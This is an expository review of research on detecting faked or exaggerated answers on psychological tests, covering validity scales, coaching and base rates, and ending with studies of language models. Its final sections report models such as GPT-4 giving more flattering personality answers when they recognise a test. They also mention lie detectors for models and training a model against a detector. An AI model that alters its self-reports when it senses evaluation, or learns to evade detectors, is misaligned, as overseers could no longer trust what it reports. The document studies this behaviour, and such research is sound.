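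De Marchi and Balboni (2018), in *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics*, used both designs in Italian prisons. They told 35 of 71 inmates with no psychiatric history to fake a mental illness and the other 36 to answer honestly. Four measures separated the two groups: two MMPI-2 scales, a PAI scale and the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS), a questionnaire about implausible symptoms. The researchers then compared 35 inmates who had been mentally ill before prison with 22 suspected malingerers, and only the SIMS separated them.

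The other scales may have failed because they cannot detect real malingerers, but the sorting may also have been wrong. The suspects were inmates who were diagnosed only after imprisonment and who reported few symptoms on a checklist. Some people become anxious in prison and then recover, and we would normally expect a malingerer to report many symptoms. The researchers had also asked the suspects to answer honestly, and the study could not benefit them.

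Researchers who test lie detectors on language models face a similar choice. If they instruct a model to lie, they know which answers are lies, but they must then show that the detector also works on lies the model tells without being instructed to.

### Over-reporting

Rogers, Sewell and colleagues (2003), in *Detection of Feigned Mental Disorders*, compiled 62 studies on faking on the MMPI-2 and added 11 studies of patients with particular diagnoses. Most of the evidence on faking came from simulations, in which people were asked to fake a disorder. For each scale, the researchers calculated how far simulators scored above healthy people and above patients, in standard deviations (*d*).

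| MMPI-2 scale | What it counts | Simulators compared with healthy people | Simulators compared with patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Answers rare in the general population | 4.05 | 2.21 |
| Fb | Rare answers in the later part of the test | 3.46 | 1.62 |
| Fp | Answers rare among psychiatric patients | 2.24 | 1.90 |
| Ds | Popular misconceptions about mental illness | 2.95 | 1.62 |
| FBS | Answers associated with exaggerated injury claims | 1.58 | 0.32 |

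The effect for F falls by almost half when the comparison group is patients instead of healthy people, while the effect for Fp hardly changes. This fits the designs of the two scales, since illness raises F more than Fp. F still has a slightly larger effect than Fp against patients, which surprised Rogers and colleagues. They nevertheless recommended Fp as the main scale because its best cut-off varied less between studies, from 4 to 9 rare answers, compared with 8 to 30 for F. Two psychologists who took their F cut-offs from different studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same test result.

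FBS did badly, probably because most simulators were pretending to have mental disorders and the scale was meant for injury claims. But a later meta-analysis of 19 studies and 3,664 people found an effect size of 0.96 for FBS, the largest of any scale it compared.

Averages across all patients also hide groups for whom the scales work poorly. Patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had an average T score of 86 on F, with a standard deviation of 22, while simulators averaged 108. If the patients' scores follow a bell curve, about one in six scores at least as high as the average simulator. On Fp the figure is about one in five. Psychologists can raise the cut-off for such patients, but a higher cut-off also misses more fakers. Rogers and colleagues estimate that flagging only people with more than nine rare answers on Fp would wrongly flag 3.9 percent of men and 1.8 percent of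 women with PTSD. Most studies did not screen their patients for faking, so Rogers and colleagues could not rule out that some of the PTSD patients were exaggerating.

The comparison group also affected the results of a meta-analysis of the F–K index, which subtracts a person's raw K score from their raw F score. In *Estimating the Efficacy of the Gough's F–K Index to Detect Simulation*, Pouso, Miranda and colleagues (2025) collected 77 effect sizes from 54 studies. The average effect size was 3.67 when they compared simulators with each study's own honest group, and 2.43 when they used a broader combined group. They concluded that the larger figure is an overestimate. Both figures are corrected upward for measurement error, so they are not directly comparable with the uncorrected ones in the table.

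Effects for the MMPI-2-RF, the next edition, are smaller. Ingram and Ternes (2016) pooled 25 studies and found effects from 1.08 for FBS to 1.43 for Fp. Sharf, Rogers and colleagues (2017) analysed 30 studies in *The Effectiveness of the MMPI-2-RF in Detecting Feigned Mental Disorders*. Genuine patients with major depression or somatoform disorders, which involve distressing physical symptoms, had average T scores above 80 on several over-reporting scales. Fp again separated fakers from patients well. The Fs scale, which counts unusual bodily complaints, caught 74 percent of people who feigned mental disorders but only 43 percent of those who feigned medical ones. A high Fs score may therefore indicate exaggeration without showing what the person is exaggerating.

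Both of these meta-analyses mixed simulators with real examinees. *The MMPI-2-RF over-reporting scales in clinical practice* (Ingram, Parkman and colleagues) left out the simulators and kept only examinees whom the original studies had classed as honest or as definite fakers. The fakers scored higher, but their averages tended to fall below the usual cut-offs, so the scales would miss many of them. Lower cut-offs would catch more fakers but also flag more honest people, because scores varied widely in both groups. The analysis excluded doubtful cases, which are common in practice, so it made the scales look better than they would in ordinary use.

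Evidence for the current edition, the MMPI-3, comes largely from simulations. Pearson's *MMPI-3 References by Topic* (2025), a reading list from the company that sells the test, lists an experiment by Reeves, Brown and Sellbom (2022). They asked 163 undergraduates to fake mental health problems as if seeking compensation, and compared them with 223 patients at community mental health services. The students outscored the patients by 1.29 standard deviations on Fp, 1.11 on RBS and 1.05 on F. These figures are Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a small correction for sample size.

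If fakers' and patients' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of 1.29 means that a randomly chosen faker would outscore a randomly chosen patient about 82 percent of the time. But on the same assumption, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5 percent of patients would catch only about 36 percent of fakers. With the MMPI-2's effect of 2.21 for the F scale, it would catch about 71 percent. The smaller effects in newer editions don't necessarily mean that the scales have got worse, because the items, instructions and comparison groups have all changed.

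Reeves and colleagues also found that faking made the MMPI-3's clinical scores less valid. Whitman, Tylicki and Ben-Porath (2021) had studied the same problem in an earlier simulation of both over-reporting and under-reporting. In *CAT-PD and MMPI-3 Validity Scales Detect Simulated Overreporting and Underreporting*, Tartak, Emery and Simms (2025) randomly assigned 484 students and online participants to answer honestly, over-report or under-report. Effects on the relevant validity scales ranged from 1.04 to 4.87. These results show that the scales respond to instructions to fake. Because none of these groups consisted of patients, the results give little evidence of how often the scales would mistake illness for faking.

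Ben-Porath, Heilbrun and Rizzo (2022) conclude in *Using the MMPI-3 in Legal Settings* that the test has a solid enough research base for use in court when psychologists use it properly. Ben-Porath co-wrote the test. They rely partly on research with the MMPI-2-RF, and they call for more work on people of color and on particular kinds of legal assessment. The evidence supports treating a high score on a validity scale as a reason to look further, but not as proof that a claimant lied.

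### Under-reporting

Researchers have paid less attention to people who hide problems than to people who exaggerate them. Of the 15 publications that Pearson lists under MMPI-3 validity scales, four mention under-reporting in their titles. Only one is about under-reporting alone, and it concerns veterans who had recently thought about death or suicide. Another is about disability claimants who over-reported and under-reported on the same test.

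Under-reporting is probably harder to detect than over-reporting, because someone who hides symptoms gives the same answers as the many people who are healthy. Invented symptoms are easier to detect because people can easily choose ones that real patients rarely have. The virtue and adjustment scales help detect under-reporting only if the person also claims to be implausibly good or calm.

Zickar and Drasgow compared two methods for catching people who fake personality tests to look good. One was a 13-item desirability scale. The other, their pattern method, looks for inflated answers on easily faked items alongside ordinary answers on the rest. They used US Army personality tests from 291 people who answered honestly, 550 who tried to look good without help, and 491 who tried after getting feedback on three practice questions about how to look good. This coaching taught people to improve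 their scores but not to avoid detection. The table gives the percentage of fakers each method caught, with the pattern method's results averaged over pairs of personality scales.

| Honest people wrongly flagged | Group of fakers | Desirability scale | Pattern method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Uncoached | 28% | 26% |
| 5% | Coached | 62% | 53% |
| 0.5% | Uncoached | 1% | 9% |
| 0.5% | Coached | 14% | 30% |

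Both methods caught more of the coached fakers because those people exaggerated more. Their personality scores were about one standard deviation above the honest group's, compared with half a standard deviation for the uncoached fakers. The size of the pattern method's advantage in the bottom two rows is uncertain because 0.5 percent of 291 is only one or two people, so a few different answers from the honest group could have moved that cut-off considerably.

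The fairest comparison with over-reporting is the healthy-people column in Rogers and colleagues' table, because the Army's honest group were not patients either. If scores follow bell curves, Fp's effect size of 2.24 would correspond to catching about 72 percent of fakers with 5 percent false positives, and F would catch nearly all of them. The desirability scale caught 28 percent of uncoached fakers. The tests and populations differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that validity scales detect under-reporting less well than over-reporting.

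Real-world evidence is harder to interpret. Parents in custody disputes have an obvious reason to look well adjusted, and in Rogers and colleagues' data they averaged 59 on K and 57 on L, compared with a general average of 50. But parents who seek custody may also be healthier or more conventional than average. This kind of study, called a differential prevalence design, compares a setting where faking should be common with one where it should be rare. It does not show which individuals faked, so researchers cannot use it to calculate sensitivity or specificity. Rogers and colleagues left such comparisons out of their estimates of how well the scales detect faking.

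### What a positive result means

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a test performs on people whose status researchers already know. A psychologist needs to know how likely it is that a person with a high score is faking, and that depends on the base rate, the proportion of fakers among the people tested. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

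Suppose a scale has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The table shows what happens when psychologists give it to 1,000 people.

| Base rate | Fakers flagged | Honest people flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The scale performs identically in all three rows, but when 1 percent of people fake, a flagged person is about 12 times as likely to be honest as to be faking. A negative result is more reliable at low base rates. With 5 percent faking, the scale passes 10 fakers and 855 honest people, so nearly 99 percent of those who pass are honest. But 95 percent of the group was honest to begin with, so passing adds little information.

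Base rates in practice are uncertain. In the studies that Darzi and colleagues reviewed, the share of examinees classed as exaggerating ranged from 17 to 67 percent. With the same scale, a flag would be correct 62 percent of the time at the low end and 94 percent at the high end. Researchers used imperfect criteria to identify exaggeration, so these shares don't establish the true base rates. The evidence on job applicants conflicts. Zickar and Drasgow compare the study in which almost half of applicants claimed experience with invented tasks to an Army study in which real applicants scored much like people who had no reason to fake.

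Specificity can also differ between settings. *Alexithymia, self-reported external gain expectations, and overreporting on symptom validity tests* cites a study of 120 neurological patients, including people with dementia or Parkinson's disease, in which 12 percent scored above the SIMS cut-off. A psychologist who assumed the false-positive rate found in healthy volunteers would overestimate how strongly a high score indicates feigned symptoms in a neurology clinic.

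A second test can help. Each flag from a scale with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 multiplies the odds of faking by 0.80/0.10, or 8. At a base rate of 5 percent, the odds start at 1 to 19. One flag raises the probability of faking to 30 percent, and a second flag from an independent test raises it to 77 percent. But two scales on the same questionnaire are rarely independent. Rogers and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between F and Fp in a sample of 50,966 patients. If an unusual illness raises both scores, the second flag adds much less evidence than an independent one would. Work records, medical findings or observation of the person outside the examination are more useful because they are less likely to share the questionnaire's errors.

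The right cut-off also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Pouso and colleagues cite Spanish Supreme Court rulings under which criminal evidence must never lead to the conviction of an innocent person, even if some guilty people go free. No questionnaire can guarantee that, and a cut-off high enough to come close would miss many fakers. An employer who uses a flag only to decide whose references to check can accept more false positives.

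### Faking or real virtue?

Researchers disagree about whether a high score on an impression-management or other desirability scale is a sign of faking or mostly reflects real traits, such as self-control and agreeableness.

The case that validity scales measure faking relies mainly on experiments that change people's reasons to look good. Scores rose when people answered publicly in Paulhus's research, and when the women in Mazza and colleagues' experiment pretended to apply for a job. The Army desirability scale also identified many of the coached fakers. Zickar and Drasgow describe a study by Lanning (1989) that combined a good-impression scale with other personality scores and identified 67 percent of students who were faking, with only 1 percent false positives. But Lanning's honest group was a mixed sample rather than students, so the formula may partly have been detecting students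 rather than faking.

The case that validity scales measure personality traits relies more on studies of people who had little reason to fake. Dåderman and colleagues, for example, found that scores were linked to agreeableness and conscientiousness. Uziel (2014) found that impression-management scores were associated with self-control in social situations rather than with deceiving others.

In another experiment, 46 participants thought aloud while completing a desirability scale and 12 personality items, and 175 judges used the transcripts to rate how honest each answer was. The judges rated answers that raise the desirability score as slightly less honest than the others, but still somewhat honest overall. Participants' total desirability scores were unrelated to how honest the judges thought they had been on the personality items. This is evidence against using the scale as a general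 measure of honesty. However, the participants knew that researchers were recording their thoughts, and people who intend to deceive may not say so aloud.

Some findings fit both views. A meta-analysis of studies of offenders found that those with higher impression-management scores reported slightly fewer problems of the kind linked to reoffending (a correlation of −0.16). These offenders may be hiding their problems, or they may have more self-control and therefore fewer problems.

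The two bodies of evidence are compatible. When nobody has a reason to fake, scores differ largely because of people's traits and sincere views of themselves. Telling half of a group to fake adds another source of difference. Differences in hiring test scores probably come from both faking and these other sources, in unknown proportions.

### Does correcting scores help?

Some test users subtract part of a person's desirability score from their personality scores instead of discarding the test. They usually predict the personality score from the desirability score and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This correction can improve hiring decisions by removing noise if the desirability scale measures faking that is unrelated to job performance, but it removes useful information if the scale measures self-control that helps people do the job.

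The possible gain is small even in the favourable case. Let *r* be the correlation between the personality score and job performance, *m* the correlation between the desirability score and job performance, and *c* the correlation between the two scores. The corrected personality score then correlates with performance at

(*r* − *cm*) / √(1 − *c*²)

Zickar and Drasgow cite a meta-analysis in which conscientiousness correlated with job-related outcomes at 0.22. Suppose *c*, the correlation between conscientiousness and desirability scores, is 0.40. If desirability scores are unrelated to performance, correcting conscientiousness scores for desirability raises their correlation with performance from 0.22 to 0.24. If desirability scores correlate with performance at 0.10, the correction lowers it to 0.20. Under these assumptions, the correction lowers the correlation whenever desirability scores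 correlate with performance above about 0.05.

Studies that checked personality scores against outside evidence have found little benefit from correcting them for social desirability. McCrae and Costa (1983) found that corrected self-reports agreed with spouses' ratings no better than uncorrected ones, and often worse. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996) pooled studies of job performance and found that personality scores predicted it essentially as well with the correction as without it.

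A correlation across all applicants can hide the effect of faking at the top of the list, where employers choose. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants fake and raise their scores by one standard deviation, as the coached Army group did. If the employer hires the 20 highest scorers, fakers would fill about six of the places, despite being only 5 percent of the applicants. This is a serious problem for the honest applicants who lose those places, but correcting the scores wouldn't necessarily solve it. Subtracting desirability scores would move some fakers down the list, along with honest applicants who scored high on desirability because they really are dutiful and self-controlled. Zickar and Drasgow mention another use for the Army's desirability scale, which is to ask high scorers to verify their answers.

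## What happens when fakers are coached?

Most of the fakers in these experiments had to work out for themselves what a sick or a healthy person would say, but a real claimant may have help. Anyone can look up a disorder or a questionnaire online, and lawyers may offer information too. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* (Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues, 2008) cites a survey in which 48 percent of US lawyers thought they should give clients information about psychological tests.

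Psychologists distinguish two kinds of coaching. Symptom coaching teaches fakers about the disorder, such as how depressed people sleep and eat. Test coaching tells them about the test, such as that it contains scales for detecting fakers and roughly how those scales work. The coached Army group in Zickar and Drasgow's study received neither kind and only practiced raising their scores.

### Why knowing the symptoms is not enough

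Symptom coaching may help fakers imitate a disorder but do little to help them avoid detection. Many validity scales count answers that real patients seldom give, and a list of symptoms doesn't tell fakers which problems patients lack.

Suppose a questionnaire has ten statements about common symptoms of depression and ten about problems that sound serious but are rare in depressed people. A patient might agree with seven of the common symptoms and one of the rare problems. An uncoached faker might agree with eight common symptoms and six rare problems. A leaflet on depression could lead her to agree with all ten common symptoms, but she would still be guessing about the rare problems and might still agree with six. If she learns instead that some statements are there to catch exaggeration, she will probably agree with fewer of both kinds, say five common symptoms and two rare problems. Her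 score for rare problems would then be close to the patient's, but she would also seem less depressed than the patient.

Accurate facts about a disorder ought to help fakers more against scales built from popular misconceptions about mental illness, such as the MMPI-2's Ds scale. However, Rogers and colleagues note that its author, Harrison Gough, chose statements that both professionals and laypeople misjudged, so a leaflet about the disorder might not correct the mistakes that Ds counts.

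### The pooled evidence

Aparcero, Picard and colleagues (2021) pooled 99 studies of feigning on the MMPI-2, with 19,536 participants. Palo Alto University's *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2* summarises their results. Symptom coaching did not affect how well the validity scales separated fakers from honest respondents. Test coaching helped fakers, but the scales still separated coached groups from honest respondents, with effect sizes between 0.89 and 1.95.

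Test coaching weakened some scales much more than others. It reduced the effect for F by about 40 percent, to 1.19, but the effect for Fp, which counts answers rare even among patients, by only about 10 percent, to 1.29. These figures imply uncoached effects of about 2.0 and 1.4. The table converts the effects into detection rates, again assuming bell curves of equal width and a cut-off that wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people.

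| Scale | Effect without test coaching | Effect with test coaching | Fakers caught without | Fakers caught with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | About 2.0 | 1.19 | 63% | 32% |
| Fp | About 1.4 | 1.29 | 41% | 36% |

Coaching eliminates the F scale's large advantage over the other scale. Part of that advantage probably came from including healthy people in the honest groups. At this cut-off, both scales would miss about two-thirds of coached fakers, so a normal score is weak evidence of honesty, though a high score remains informative. The title of Palo Alto University's summary is therefore too confident.

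FBS did worst overall. Fakers averaged T scores of around 100 on the other scales but only about 85 on FBS. Aparcero's team suggests that this may be due to how its developers chose the items, as well as its narrow focus on injury claims.

### Warnings and explanations

Coaching usually combines a warning that exaggeration gets people caught with an explanation of how the scales catch them. Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two in *The Impact of Different Forms of Coaching on the Structured Inventory*. They used the SIMS, the 75-item true-or-false questionnaire about implausible symptoms.

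The researchers asked 224 students to imagine that they had developed anxiety and depression after a traffic accident and had since largely recovered, but still wanted compensation. One group read only this story, and four other groups received additional information. For comparison, the researchers tested 58 patients who really had become anxious and depressed after an accident. The patients had already settled their claims, so they had little to gain from exaggerating. The table shows the share of each group that the SIMS flagged at its two recommended cut-offs.

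| Group | Average SIMS score | Flagged above 14 | Flagged above 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story only | 22.0 | 89% | 78% |
| Story and symptom facts | 18.6 | 98% | 89% |
| Story and warning | 19.0 | 82% | 59% |
| Story, symptom facts and warning | 19.7 | 80% | 69% |
| Story and explanation of validity tests | 16.6 | 78% | 58% |
| Patients | 8.7 | 17% | 10% |

Fakers who were given facts about symptoms were, if anything, easier to catch. They scored lower on average than the story-only group, but their scores all fell between 13 and 27, so nearly all of them were above the lower cut-off. The story-only group's scores ranged from 9 to 67.

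A simple warning helped fakers about as much as an explanation of how validity tests work. At the higher cut-off, the SIMS flagged 26 of the 44 students who received only a warning and 26 of the 45 who received the explanation. The groups are too small to support finer distinctions. For example, the difference of ten percentage points between the two warned groups amounts to about five students.

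A faker must pass the validity scale and also appear ill. The students who had learned how validity tests work averaged 6.9 on a 63-point depression questionnaire, compared with 20.9 for the patients. On a similar anxiety questionnaire they averaged 16.9, compared with 24.8. Yet they still claimed almost twice as many implausible symptoms on the SIMS as the patients did. They had held back on symptoms they needed to show, and their depression scores would have given an insurer little reason to pay them.

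### Coaching and memory tests

Effort tests rely on fakers mistaking an easy task for a hard one, and coaching could correct that mistake. In the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM), a person studies 50 line drawings and then picks each one out of a pair. A score below 45 suggests poor effort.

Jelicic, Ceunen and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting coached feigning using the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM)*, gave the TOMM and the SIMS to 90 people at Maastricht University, most of them students. Thirty answered honestly, 30 feigned the effects of a head injury after being coached on symptoms, and 30 feigned them after being coached on both symptoms and tests. The TOMM detected 97 percent of the group coached only on symptoms and 87 percent of the group coached on both. The SIMS detected 93 and 86 percent, respectively. Only two of the 30 people coached on both passed every measure.

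Jelicic and colleagues conclude that both tests are relatively resistant to coaching. That is a fair reading, since the difference between 97 and 87 percent is only three people out of 30. But every faker received at least symptom coaching and a warning, so the experiment can't show how much those helped. The test coaching was brief and general. The honest group was healthy, so the absence of false positives is weak evidence of how patients would do.

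Rüsseler and colleagues included patients and found a larger effect. A week before testing, they gave 90 healthy people sealed instructions to feign a brain injury. A third received only a story about a car accident, a third also received facts about symptoms, and a third received those facts and advice about effort tests. Another 33 healthy people and 33 patients with head injuries, most of them severe, did their best on the tests.

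In each of the main test's 100 items, people saw a simple drawing and then chose which of two complicated drawings contained it. The patients averaged 97.8 correct answers. The fakers who had only the story averaged 88.1, those with symptom facts 85.1, and those with both kinds of coaching 93.7. The researchers combined the first two faking groups because their results hardly differed. The table shows how many people the test flagged at two cut-offs.

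| Flagged if correct answers are below | Patients | Fakers without test coaching | Fakers with test coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 27% | 88% | 68% |
| 95 | 10% | 63% | 42% |

Rüsseler and colleagues emphasise the results for the more lenient cut-off, but that cut-off would be hard to use in practice because it also flagged 46 percent of the healthy people who were doing their best. With the stricter cut-off, which is more realistic, the test missed more than half of the fakers who had received test coaching.

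The paper's published numbers do not support its report that slow answers revealed test-coached fakers as often as other fakers, which would make response time unusually resistant to coaching. One cut-off flags anyone slower than 633 milliseconds and supposedly clears 90 percent of the patients, although the patients averaged 870 milliseconds.

### Experiments in which coaching made no difference

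Several experiments found no benefit even from test coaching. In *The Predictive Capacity of the MMPI-2 and PAI Validity Scales and Indexes*, Bagby, Nicholson and colleagues (2002) told some participants about the validity scales and how they worked, then asked everyone to fake on both inventories. When compared with 75 psychiatric patients, the coached group was no more successful at faking than the uncoached group. The best measures for telling fakers from patients were the Fp scale on the MMPI-2 and the Rogers Discriminant Function on the PAI, a formula based on the pattern of scores across many scales.

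*Detecting Feigned PTSD Using the Personality Assessment Inventory* (Thomas, Hopwood and colleagues, 2012) also found that coaching had little effect when people feigned PTSD. But the PAI's Negative Impression Management scale, which counts unusual symptoms, was among the most effective scales in this experiment, whereas Bagby's team had found it ineffective. *Effects of Test-Strategy Coaching on Measures of Competency to Stand Trial* (Springman and Vandenberg, 2009) also found that coached and uncoached fakers looked similar.

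Coaching also had no apparent effect on detection in an experiment with the current MMPI-3. In that experiment, 154 people feigned PTSD or major depression after learning about the symptoms and the validity scales, and 150 did so without help.

The disagreement may arise partly because coaching helps people fake some disorders more than others. In one experiment, 265 undergraduates each feigned schizophrenia, PTSD or generalised anxiety on the MMPI-2 and the PAI. Half received both kinds of coaching. Among students feigning PTSD or anxiety, those who were coached passed the MMPI-2's validity scales significantly more often. The correlation between being coached and passing was 0.43 for PTSD, 0.40 for anxiety and zero for schizophrenia. Results on the PAI were similar, with correlations of 0.37 for PTSD, 0.35 for anxiety and a non-significant 0.16 for schizophrenia.

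Hallucinations and delusions are rare, so a person who wants to appear psychotic may have to claim some of the strange experiences that F and Fp count. Someone feigning anxiety can claim fewer of them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers also had no patients for comparison and did not check whether the students who passed still appeared to have the disorder. Some may have passed by reporting very few symptoms.

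Other evidence suggests that schizophrenia isn't a complete exception. Rogers, Bagby and Chakraborty (1993) coached people and asked them to feign schizophrenia on the MMPI-2. Learning about schizophrenia did not help them avoid detection, but learning about the validity scales did.

### Expert fakers

The evidence that symptom coaching doesn't help fakers comes mostly from studies of people who have read a short description of a disorder. For example, *The effects of symptom information coaching on the feigning of adult ADHD* (Edmundson, Berry and colleagues, 2017) found that giving one group of students information about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had no significant effect on their success at feigning it. Years of training, or having had the disorder, could give a faker a much better idea of what patients do and do not report.

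In an MMPI-2-RF study, untrained undergraduates and more sophisticated fakers feigned depression, schizophrenia or PTSD. The sophisticated fakers had either advanced training in mental disorders or personal experience of the disorder they feigned. The researchers compared both groups with patients who had those diagnoses. The sophisticated fakers produced scores more like the patients' and escaped detection more often, but the validity scales still identified most of them. The revised version of Fp worked best for every disorder and both levels of sophistication.

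This result doesn't necessarily contradict the pooled evidence on symptom coaching. Graduate students in clinical psychology probably know something about both depression and the MMPI's validity scales, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of knowledge. People who have had a disorder may have a different advantage, since they know which problems they never had.

### Hiding problems

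Coaching appears to help under-reporters more than over-reporters. In *Effects of Information About Validity Scales on Underreporting of Symptoms*, Berry, Baer and Wetter (1995) offered students incentives to hide problems on the MMPI-2. One group knew nothing about the validity scales, one got general information, and one got detailed information. The under-reporting scales worked well against the uninformed group but were much less effective against both informed groups.

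The virtue scales detect under-reporters only when they overdo it, so a faker may need little more than a warning against overdoing it. That would explain why even general information weakened detection so much, but it is an inference from how the scales work. The experiment did not examine how the informed students chose their answers.

One scale, the Wiggins Social Desirability scale (Wsd), did show what Berry and colleagues call promising resistance to coaching. Rogers and colleagues also suggest that Wsd may detect defensiveness better than L and K do, but this isn't independent support because they rely on a 1992 review by Berry and the same two colleagues.

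The evidence is also thinner than for over-reporting. Picard, Aparcero and colleagues found 27 studies of whether the MMPI-2 and MMPI-2-RF can detect people who make themselves look better than they are, fewer than a third as many as in the meta-analysis of coached feigning. Students may also have few serious problems to hide. A severely depressed pilot who wants to keep flying would have to deny much more, and might find it harder to answer convincingly even after coaching.

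### What makes a scale resistant?

None of these experiments changed one feature of a scale and kept everything else the same. Any explanation of why some scales resist coaching is therefore an inference from scales that differ in many ways, including length and subject matter.

The difference between F and Fp suggests that a scale resists coaching better when knowing how it works doesn't reveal which answers it counts. A faker who learns that the MMPI-2 counts unusual answers can avoid whatever sounds bizarre, which probably removes many of the answers that count toward F. To avoid the answers that count toward Fp, the faker would need to know which complaints are rare even among psychiatric patients. Few people know this, and general advice doesn't supply it. *MMPI-2 Item Endorsements in Dissociative Identity Disorder vs. Simulators* (Brand, Chasson and colleagues, 2016) adds some support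 from an unusually difficult case. Patients with dissociative identity disorder often score high on Fp, but it was still the most useful scale for distinguishing them from coached and uncoached fakers.

A test's resistance to coaching may also depend on whether fakers can avoid detection without appearing less ill. On a symptom questionnaire, exaggerating less lowers both the validity score and the apparent severity of the illness, as it did for the coached students in the SIMS experiment. But a person can do well on an effort test and still complain of poor memory elsewhere. If this mattered a great deal, the SIMS should have resisted coaching better than the TOMM did in the Maastricht experiment. The two resisted it about equally well, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

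Combining many scores in a complex formula does not seem to be enough to prevent coached faking. The Rogers Discriminant Function is such a formula, and it should be difficult to outwit because respondents can't easily work out how each answer affects the result. The results from Bagby's team fit that expectation, but in the experiment with 265 undergraduates, coaching significantly lowered the function's scores among students who feigned PTSD.

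The amount of coaching also matters. Participants in these experiments typically read some instructions and took the test once, whereas real claimants could prepare for months. But university students may be better than most claimants at using what they are told. No one in these experiments could practise repeatedly against a scale and see the score each time, as a developer could when training a language model against a detector.

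Using several tests can make coaching less effective, depending on how psychologists combine the results. Jelicic and colleagues counted a person as faking if any one measure flagged them, and nearly all the coached fakers failed at least one. The same rule would also wrongly flag every patient who got a false positive on any one test. Rüsseler and colleagues instead averaged the scores from three memory tests. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 25 percent of patients, the average caught only 20 percent of the test-coached fakers. The best of the three tests caught far more on its own at a similar false-positive rate, so including the two weaker tests made detection worse.

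## Do language models make themselves look good on questionnaires?

Researchers have given language models many of the questionnaires that psychologists give to people, often Big Five questionnaires. These score openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). Most people consider it desirable to score high on the first four and low on neuroticism. Researchers can measure whether a language model's answers become more flattering when the circumstances change, whatever its scores represent.

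### Answers change when the test is recognisable

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, reported the first clear sign of such a change. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, and put between 1 and 20 questions in each prompt. Every prompt started a new conversation, so the model could not see the earlier ones. Twenty statements on topics such as making friends are easier to recognize as a personality test than a single statement is. The table shows the average scores of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

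| Trait | One question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the desirable direction, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations, enough to take an average person to about the 88th percentile. The other seven models' scores moved the same way. When the number of questions per prompt rose from one to ten, the change ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4. Scores tended to change more for larger or newer models than for their predecessors.

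A longer prompt reveals the test, but it also has other effects, such as letting a model make its answers consistent with each other. To isolate the effect of knowing about the test, Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and asked it a single question. This had about the same effect as asking five questions at once. Separately, they showed models five randomly chosen questions and asked where they came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for PaLM 2 and 45 percent for GPT-3.5. But recognition can't be the only influence, because even the larger of the two Claude 3 models changed by only 0.62 standard deviations.

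The scores could also have risen because GPT-4 agreed with more statements as the list grew. To test this, the researchers wrote one version of the questionnaire in which agreement always raised the trait score and another in which it always lowered it. If GPT-4 had only become more likely to agree, its extraversion score would have fallen in the second version. Scores in that version still moved in the desirable direction, by 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 in the first. Agreement may therefore explain part of the effect, but not all of it. The reversed statements also contained negations, which may have affected the answers in other ways.

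Rewording the questions, shuffling them and changing how randomly the model picked its words made little difference. Rewording was an important check because models have probably seen these questionnaires in training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, 2026) tested 21 models and found strong evidence that they had memorised items from a popular Big Five questionnaire and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

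The experiment resembles Paulhus's comparison of anonymous and public answers, but nobody established that the answers to single questions were the honest ones. When asked single questions, GPT-4 scored exactly 3.00 on extraversion, the midpoint of the scale. A model would also score 3.00 if it treated questions about parties as inapplicable to software. The longer prompts may have moved GPT-4 from noncommittal answers to a description of itself that its training favoured. GPT-4's answers depended on signs of a test, but we can't tell which set was more accurate.

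### Matched pairs and instructed faking

A forced-choice questionnaire with equally flattering options should reduce this kind of change. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested this on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers needed to know what an undistorted answer would be, so they invented 50 people. For each one they drew five trait scores at random, while preserving how the traits correlate in real populations. They turned the scores into short descriptions, with adjectives and qualifiers such as "extremely" or "a bit", and told the models to answer as the person described. Each model answered for every person under two instructions: to be as honest as possible, and to give a really good impression.

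To match the statements, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the desirability of 100 statements 30 times, on a scale from 1 to 9. As a check, the two models also rated 100 adjectives, and their ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs, each with statements about two different traits, so that the largest difference in desirability within a pair was as small as possible. For example, "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" were both rated 8.07, and two unflattering statements, "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties", were both rated 1.03. The largest difference within any pair was 0.18 points, and the average was 0.03.

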